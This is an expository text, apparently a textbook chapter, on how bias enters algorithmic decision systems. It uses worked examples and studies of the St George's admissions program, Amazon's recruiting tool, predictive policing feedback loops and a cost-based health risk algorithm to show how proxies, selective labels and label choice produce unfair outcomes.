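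In November 1986, by his own account, Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was processing applications. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19, which would have meant an interview. When Evans changed the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which would have meant a rejection, since higher scores were worse. Evans told him that the program penalised race much more heavily than sex. Franglen then came into the room, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

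Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. Collier says they wrote the day after the discovery in November, while the BMJ editorial says the commission learned of it in December. He also says the program was introduced in 1982, but according to the BMJ it had by then been closely matching the panel for about three years. He may mean the year of full adoption. Neither difference affects the account of what the program did.

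The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias. It said that everyone who takes part in selection is responsible for finding out what such a program contains, and that no person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted selectors trained to recognise the risk of discrimination. It chose not to serve the formal notice that the law allowed. A government answer in Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

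### Why deleting race or sex often fails

Deleting the sensitive field may not remove the bias, because other features can carry the same information, as surname and place of birth did at St George's. A model can come to rely on these features without anyone intending it, because a training algorithm will use any feature that helps it match the labels.

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply to a school, 200 of them from a minority. Selectors interview 30% of the majority and 15% of the minority. The developer deletes race but keeps place of birth, and 90% of the minority applicants were born abroad, compared with 5% of the majority. The model then learns these interview rates:

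$$\text{born abroad: } \frac{0.15\times 180+0.30\times 40}{220}\approx 17.7\% \qquad \text{born in the country: } \frac{0.15\times 20+0.30\times 760}{780}\approx 29.6\%$$

Minority applicants now score 18.9% on average and majority applicants 29.0%, so the gap has narrowed from 15 points to about 10. But the 40 majority applicants born abroad are now penalised too. Adding surnames, schools or postcodes would let the model reproduce more of the original gap.

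Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool that it began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, describes 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that the tool was marking down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Its engineers made the programs neutral to these terms, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which a list of sensitive terms would be unlikely to include.

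The shortage of women's résumés does not fully explain the penalty. If Amazon had hired 10% of its male applicants and 10% of equally qualified female applicants, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict who got hired, however few women applied. The penalty could have come from labels that recorded a preference for men, or from a model that scored people by their resemblance to past applicants or employees. Goodman gives the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Dastin does not specify what the models learned to predict, so the published evidence does not show which of these happened.

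The case also does not show how many women missed out on a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Keeping the sensitive attribute can be more useful than deleting it. In the example above, if the training data includes each applicant's race, place of birth has no further effect in the model. The school could then score everyone as if they belonged to the majority, which would remove the penalty. This works because the selectors' prejudice took a simple form, which real prejudice may not. Records of race and sex are also needed to measure the problem. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the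 national application form, because without knowing how many people from each group had applied, nobody could tell whether a school was admitting a fair share.

A developer can also choose a different label for the model to predict. A medical school could use students' examination results instead of selectors' gradings of applicants, but it only has examination results for the students it admitted.

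### Outcomes known only for the people let through

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and their files look identical. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 400 who make the best impression, and 360 of those repay. A model trained on the bank's records learns that people with this file repay 90% of the time. Nobody knows how many of the other 600 would have repaid, so the true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 36% (if none would have) to 96% (if all would have).

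*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols, where $X$ is the applicant's recorded features, $Y=1$ means repayment and $D=1$ means approval. The bank wants $P(Y=1\mid X)$, the probability that a person with those features repays. Its records give $P(Y=1\mid X, D=1)$, the probability that such a person repays *given that an officer approved them*. If 60% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true repayment rate across all 1,000 applicants is 72%. A bank that trusts the model and approves everyone would expect 100 defaults and get 280.

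The error can favour the people whom officers treated unfairly. If officers approved only immigrants who made an exceptional impression, those immigrants would repay unusually often, and a model trained on repayment would overestimate how often immigrants in general repay. A model trained on the officers' approvals would score immigrants too low. Because the same prejudice distorts the two models in opposite directions, a developer who knows only that the data are "biased" cannot tell whether to raise or lower immigrants' scores.

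An ordinary test will not reveal the problem, because the test cases also come from approved applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants. It also describes the problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if it releases them.

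The most direct remedy is to approve some people whom the current rule would refuse and see what happens. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates from groups on which it has little data, since interviewing them yields more information. They tested it on almost 90,000 applications to one large company over 40 months. The algorithm improved both the quality and the diversity of the people selected for interview, compared with the company's own choices. The company had rejected roughly 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, according to an account from MIT Sloan, so for many of the algorithm's choices the researchers had to estimate how an interview would have gone. A bank that explores this way loses money on defaults, and a court could hardly release defendants just to collect data.

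Courts can instead learn from disagreements between judges, a method that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants more or less at random. The strict judge releases 500, of whom 50 reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 170 reoffend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 400 additional releases account for 120 additional reoffenders, which gives an estimated reoffending rate of 30% for people whom only the strict judge would detain. This comparison provides no estimate for the 100 whom both judges would detain.

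*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes with the predictions of human decision-makers where they nearly always agree. This is sensible if they agree because the cases are clear, but if the reason is a shared prejudice, the developer has put prejudiced decisions back into the labels.

A decision can change a person's outcome as well as determine whose outcome is recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats these intervention effects as a separate fault from selective labels. For instance, a borrower may repay because an officer offered a low interest rate, in which case the record overstates how likely the same person would be to repay at a higher rate.

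### Arrest records and the patrols they direct

Police records have a similar gap, because many offences enter them only if an officer sees them. Officers may also treat the same behaviour differently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, so its measure of speed did not depend on the police. Minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Labels based on arrests, including those in the COMPAS data, can have this kind of fault even after someone corrects the missing cutoff.

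PredPol, a commercial system that US police forces used to decide where to patrol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raised the predicted crime rate nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a journalist's explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while police are not everywhere, so they miss some crimes.

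Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. Estimated rates of drug use were similar for Black and white residents, but the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often, even though it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes and not race.

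This was a simulation. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's actual predictions, points out that Lum and Isaac did not have access to them. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent comparison. She added that the feedback part of their simulation, which assumes that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, does not depend on where drug use occurs. In that part, the algorithm's predictions concentrated crime more and more heavily in the places it had already chosen.

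Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this loop with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each crime on record, marked with its neighbourhood. Each day goes as follows:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the neighbourhood marked on it. If 60% of the balls are marked B, the officer has a 60% chance of going to B.
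2. The officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A, or an 11% chance in B.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball for that neighbourhood goes into the urn. Nobody records crimes in the other neighbourhood.

Patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to B on $11/21$ of days, or about 52.4%. If $p$ is B's present share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

$$\frac{0.11\,p}{0.11\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

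When $p$ is 50%, the formula correctly gives 52.4%. But those new balls raise $p$, and when $p$ reaches 60%, the formula gives 62.3%. B's share of new balls is always higher than its current share of the urn, so $p$ tends to keep rising past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B, although B has barely more crime than A. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates but the urn starts with 60 balls for B and 40 for A, the officer will, on average, continue to go to B 60% of the time, because nothing corrects the unequal start.

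They also ran the model with Oakland figures. For the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but the model moved towards sending 100% there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of the crime records from places that officers patrol more often. If both neighbourhoods have a 10% crime rate and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each, matching the equal crime rates. The correction assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice and record a crime in either place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that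 it may fail where this assumption is false, and the Florida speeding figures are a reason to doubt the assumption.

Real cities behave less regularly than the urn. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot spot policing, an older, simpler method that sends officers where recorded crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops, but the bias sometimes shrank for a while as the pattern of crime changed. Its direction also depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's bias shifted increasingly towards sending police to Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted towards white ones in most settings. These findings show that a city cannot assume the Oakland result applies to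 it, although the simulation treats recorded crimes as all real crimes and so cannot measure any bias already in the records.

### Whether copying human decisions adds harm

The BMJ editorial said the St George's program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". That is a fair account of where the bias came from, but the program may still have added harm.

A model can copy people's tendencies accurately and still make more extreme decisions than they did. Suppose a school's selectors interview 55% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. A model that learns these rates scores each of these men 0.55 and each of these women 0.45. If the school then interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it will interview all of the men and none of the women. In practice, other features would spread out the scores and soften the effect, but a threshold can still widen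 a gap that the model has learned correctly.

St George's wanted its program to make selection consistent, but consistency also removes an applicant's chance of meeting a fairer selector. Suppose a woman applies to five schools, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing her an interview out of prejudice. The chance that all five refuse her for that reason is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same program, and it has a 30% chance of penalising someone like her, she has a 30% chance of losing all five interviews. No other school used St George's program, so this did not happen there, but it could happen when a vendor sells one model to many employers.

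Models sometimes compare favourably with human decisions. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders studied its use in Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. Semsar and colleagues object that this study did not examine where police become concentrated after long use. In their simulation, PredPol divided police more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods than the older methods in five of eight settings, but its bias grew faster by most of their measures. Switching from hot spot policing to PredPol could therefore reduce bias at first but increase it later.

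Software can also make a decision harder to challenge. Lum and Isaac argue that a police chief could once be expected to justify where officers went, but a computer's recommendation appears scientific and neutral even when it repeats old prejudices. The dean of St George's similarly answered Collier by telling him he would not understand the program.

The best argument for the program is that someone could test it. Collier changed two facts about one applicant and saw the effect at once. Nobody can do this with a human panel, because its members would remember the first version of the application. St George's admitted a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most other London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the BMJ editorial expressed concern about what this implied about the other schools.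 But the program did all the first screening for about four years, even though anyone could have tested it in minutes. During that time, a committee approved it and a manager silenced the administrator who objected.

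## Choosing what the model should predict

A medical school that stops training its model on selectors' gradings must choose something else for the model to predict. It could choose examination results, graduation, or patients' later ratings of its doctors, and each would favour different applicants. None of these is the same as being a good doctor, which is what the school cares about. Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the true outcome. A developer can introduce it by picking the wrong column of a dataset, even if every entry is accurate.

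### How a vague aim becomes a column

Developers usually have to start with data that somebody else collected for another purpose, whereas a researcher who wants to measure mathematical ability would normally design a test before collecting scores. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose their labels. Most worked by trial and adjustment, and some borrowed a label from an earlier project. One wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students, so they predicted school grades from standardised test scores and treated lower grades than expected as a sign of poor work ethic. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. That was easier partly because the features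 included blood markers closely related to how doctors define kidney disease.

The interviewees cared about validity, meaning how well the label captures the construct, but they also wanted a label that was simple, cheap, usable at other institutions and possible to predict. Several had a firm minimum for predictive performance, and one required an AUC of at least 0.7. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) They were more flexible about validity, which no single number measures. A team that works this way will tend to move towards labels that are easy to predict, whether or not they are valid.

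The column they settle on can be some distance from the original aim. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared the two for eight systems, including these five:

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
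| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
| Navigate | Whether a student will drop out | Varies by college, for example enrolment the following autumn |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

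Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. They had access that outside researchers rarely get, to the product's features, label and scores and to the patients' later health. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

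The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified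 group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted cost well for both groups. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score later have the same average outcome, regardless of group. At the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Because these gaps are small, a test against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

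The problem was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The gap was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but their data cannot separate these.

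### Perfect predictions of the wrong outcome

A simple example shows why a better algorithm would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000. The number of conditions at which a patient qualifies is

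$$\text{group A: } \frac{9{,}000}{2{,}000} = 4.5 \qquad\qquad \text{group B: } \frac{9{,}000}{1{,}600} = 5.625$$

Conditions are counted in whole numbers, so patients in group A qualify with five and patients in group B need six. A patient with five conditions costs $10,000 in group A and gets a place, but costs $8,000 in group B and does not. The model already predicts cost without error, so more data or a more powerful algorithm would not change this. Lowering the cutoff to $8,000 would admit the group B patient, but also everyone in group A with four conditions. If the model predicted the number of conditions instead, a cutoff of five would treat the groups alike.

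Leaving race out of the features does not prevent this. The hospital's software used detailed data on past costs, and if the health system spent little on a patient last year, it will probably spend little on them next year too.

### The same data with three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on a random two thirds of the data, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores in the held-out third of the data.

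| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The Black share of the group varied much more, and was almost twice as high with the model trained on conditions as with the one trained on total costs. The experiment did not compare different algorithms, so it does not directly show whether the choice of label matters more than the choice of algorithm. It does show that changing the label can affect who gets help far more than it affects the usual measures of performance.

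The 26.7% figure is also a more realistic guide to what a new label could achieve than the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, because the simulation swapped patients according to how ill they turned out to be, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level, at the same rates, and 26.9% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health at each level. The doctors made up only about a tenth of the difference between those two figures.

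### What the manufacturer did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With everything else unchanged, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

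A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the manufacturer as Optum. The company thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said health systems were meant to consider the cost model alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. That describes the intended use fairly, but the enrolment figures suggest that doctors' expertise made little difference at this hospital.

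New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told it to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, and considered the results unlawful even if unintended. In the letter, quoted in another report in the AI Incident Database, they objected that a system relying on past spending favours white patients, who have had better access to care.

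Another vendor, Milliman, applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias. Both models rely on diagnoses. A vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but Milliman at least compared scores with patients' health.

It is less clear whether Optum changed its product. The 84% reduction came from a trial on the company's data, and Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include improvements in a later version. In 2023 Wang and colleagues still listed cost as ImpactPro's label, but their source was the 2019 study, so the listing does not show whether Optum had changed the label by then.

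### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer who cannot replace a biased label can still choose the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail when the label is biased. The usual reason for that advice is that a training algorithm can ignore features that do not help.

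Their main example is a model that predicts arrest when the court wants to predict crime. Suppose, for illustration, that two areas each have 1,000 residents, of whom 200 offend ten times a year and 800 offend once. An offence leads to an arrest 15% of the time in the heavily policed area and 5% of the time in the lightly policed one. A frequent offender then has about an 80% chance of being arrested at least once a year in the heavily policed area and about a 40% chance in the lightly policed one.

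| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders with an arrest this year | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Rare offenders with an arrest this year | 120 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Frequent offenders as a share of those with an arrest | 57% | 67% |
| Chance that someone with an arrest has another next year | 52% | 28% |

If a model's only input is that these people have an arrest on record, it gives each of them a 45% chance of another. If the developer adds the area as a feature, the prediction rises to 52% in the more heavily policed area and falls to 28% in the lightly policed one. These predictions are correct for arrests, but as a guide to crime, both have moved in the wrong direction. People with an arrest in the lightly policed area are more likely to be frequent offenders, because it usually takes more offending to get arrested there.

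The general result compares a model with and without a candidate feature $Z$. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the label, and $X$ the features the model already has. Without $Z$, the model predicts $\hat Y_X$, the average label among people with the same $X$. With $Z$, it predicts $\hat Y_{X,Z}$, the average label among people with the same $X$ and $Z$. Write $D = \hat Y_{X,Z} - \hat Y_X$ for the amount by which adding $Z$ changes someone's prediction. Among people with the same $X$, these changes average zero, and the theorem's central equation becomes

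$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big] - E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big] = E[D^2] - 2\,E[D\,Y]$$

Here $E$ means the average over the population. The left side is the increase in squared error, measured against the true outcome. On the right, $E[D^2]$ is positive whenever $Z$ changes any predictions. The other term reduces the error only if $Z$ tends to raise predictions for people whose true outcomes are higher than those of others with the same $X$. If $Z$ tends to lower those predictions, or has no relation to the true outcome, adding it increases the error. In the example, adding $Z$ raises the squared error, measured against whether someone is a frequent offender, from 0.263 to 0.284.

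For a single feature $Z$ with a linear effect on the prediction, this means the modeler should leave $Z$ out if, among people who match on all the other features, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. This rule doesn't identify every harmful feature, since one whose two correlations have the same sign can still do damage if its link to the true outcome is weak. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

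A developer can calculate how an input correlates with the label, but normally has to assume how it correlates with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on the same inputs plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without the district input did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with it did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The developer cannot tell from the arrest data which assumption is right, and so needs other evidence about how arrests come about.

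The health example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues provides firmer evidence because it includes a measure of illness. It uses a synthetic version of the data from the Obermeyer study, created to protect patients' privacy. The researchers compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 features and the other with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients. The comparison does not show which of the 22 omitted features made the larger model perform worse. A team with such good records of illness would do better to predict illness directly, but many teams have only the proxy. The researchers suggest that these teams collect the true outcome for a small sample, which may be enough for choosing features even if it is too small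 for training.

### How to test a proxy

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose questions to help a team discuss whether a prediction task is legitimate and its data suitable. The team can check the answers to some of these questions.

The easiest check is to train the same model on several plausible labels and compare whom each version selects. If the versions select nearly the same people, the team can worry less about which label it chose. If one label doubles some group's share of the people selected, as in the health study, the team needs a reason for its choice. Agreement between labels is reassuring only if their errors would have different causes. Medical costs and the number of appointments, for instance, both depend on access to a doctor, so both could be wrong in the same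 way.

It is therefore better to compare the label with something recorded by a different process, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and blood pressure readings. Their preferred label, chronic conditions, needs this check too, because a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. Black patients in the hospital's data made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count of conditions may understate how ill they were.

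The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed used practical versions of this check. One compared the rate of a disease in diagnostic codes with its known prevalence. Another, who was defining diseases in pets, asked a vet to look for misclassified animals and revised the definition 20 to 30 times. A third had proper reading scores from only a few schools, so they predicted reading ability from pupils' work in an early online lesson and checked the predictions against those scores. Asking what else could change the label also helps. A long stay in an emergency department may reflect staff shortages or crowding as much as illness.

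Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, developed a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression should not turn out to measure anxiety instead. The version for several acceptable labels works as follows:

1. The developer lists acceptable outcomes, such as grades and passing the bar exam, and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race.
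2. For each outcome separately, the developer rescales the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose.
3. For each person, the developer calculates the loss on every outcome and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
4. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than the acceptable ones by more than chance would explain.

Coston tried the test on a model that uses law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A version trained specifically to hide race also failed.

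The 91% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because 93% of the people in the data are white. A model with no information could give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and its squared loss would be only 0.005 for each white person, compared with 0.25 for a 50% guess about above-median grades. Even a useless model would therefore seem to predict race well, and rescaling the scores does not remove this advantage. AUC gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on. These results support Coston's concern about the model without relying on the 91% figure.

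Coston also tested whether COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict being Black or being under 25. The scores did not pass either test, although the result for race narrowly missed the required significance level (0.0255 against 0.025). Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because there may have been too little data to pass. A pass would also have limited meaning, because a model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

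### Whether cost was a reasonable target

Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice. The programme aimed partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Insurance claims record cost precisely in one unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes spending as a common benchmark for medical need. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they predicted cost, so a vendor that predicted something else might have looked worse.

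Even if saving money were the only aim, avoidable cost would be a better label than total cost, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In the retraining experiment, the patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. The share of selected patients who were Black was also higher, at 21.0% compared with 14.1%. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the share of avoidable costs was 18.2%, so a health system could have chosen patients by illness and done almost as well on this measure as with the total-cost model.

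The defence also depends on what the vendor tells its customers. A health system may decide to spend its budget where the savings are greatest, but it cannot debate whether that is fair if it believes the score measures need. The software's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs.

None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Using any of them assumes that the patients with the greatest needs or costs will gain the most. Someone with advanced kidney failure might have very high costs that extra appointments could no longer reduce. Estimating benefit would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally with places assigned at random.

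### Whether to base the decision on a prediction

Wang and colleagues argue that changing the label does not go far enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS and the health software fit this definition. Software that applies fixed welfare rules does not, and neither does PredPol, which makes predictions about places.

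"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of their future. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move, and tutoring would help only the first. The label may not match the construct, and the people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge. Many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. One study found that a model with two features predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups. A proper system of appeals costs money, which reduces the savings from automation. Finally, people respond to the score. A proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant would have favored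 patients whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened young patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for its rejection.

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven flaws in eight systems and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. They chose the eight systems from 47 examples for being consequential, widespread and well documented, and much of the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. The survey is good evidence that these flaws recur in important systems. The claim that the flaws are unavoidable depends more on the reasoning behind each objection than on the survey.

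Supporters of prediction reply that the alternatives are often worse. Human judgement is inconsistent and expensive, and the doctors in the health study did little to correct the scores. Written rules can be crude, and interest groups can lobby for a favoured category. Some economists also argue that many decisions need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case like this, because the effect of the decision always mattered too. They add that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often as accurate as machine learning.

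Whatever replaces the prediction still has to measure something. A rule that admits everyone with five chronic conditions still misses patients whose conditions no doctor has diagnosed. Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard, but somebody has to define the standard. With either method, though, a patient can read the rule and dispute it. A lottery also means that nobody has to claim to distinguish between people whose futures nobody can predict, although Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries may be unsuitable for setting bail.

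Obermeyer and colleagues are more optimistic and regard label bias as fixable. Their 84% reduction in bias partly supports this, but they measured bias against recorded conditions, which may themselves be biased. How much mismatch is tolerable depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues ask for stronger justification when a system imposes a burden, such as detention, rather than offering an opportunity, and when people have no alternative to the system. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available replacement would cause other serious harms.

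One can accept the proposal to put the burden of proof on developers without rejecting prediction altogether. Under that proposal, Optum would have had to show, before selling the software, that health care costs reflected medical need equally well for Black and white patients. The diagnoses and blood tests that revealed the problem were already in the hospital's records.

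## Training the model and choosing between candidates

A developer with sound labels and a representative sample can still produce a model that works badly for some people. During training, the developer also makes choices that affect the result, including what to minimise, how large the model may be, and which of several candidates to keep.

### What minimising average loss does to small groups

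Suppose the training data cover 950 people in a majority group and 50 in a minority group, and the developer has two candidate models. Each mistake counts equally in the table.

| | Majority error rate | Minority error rate | Expected mistakes | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 47.5 + 20 = 67.5 | 6.75% |
| Model B | 7% | 10% | 66.5 + 5 = 71.5 | 7.15% |

Training selects Model A because it makes four fewer mistakes than Model B overall, although it is wrong about two in five people in the minority. Model B would make 15 fewer mistakes about the minority but 19 more about the majority. If the error rates stayed the same and the minority made up more than 6.25% of the data, Model B would have the lower average error. A group's share of the data can therefore decide which model the developer gets, even when nobody intends to favour anyone.

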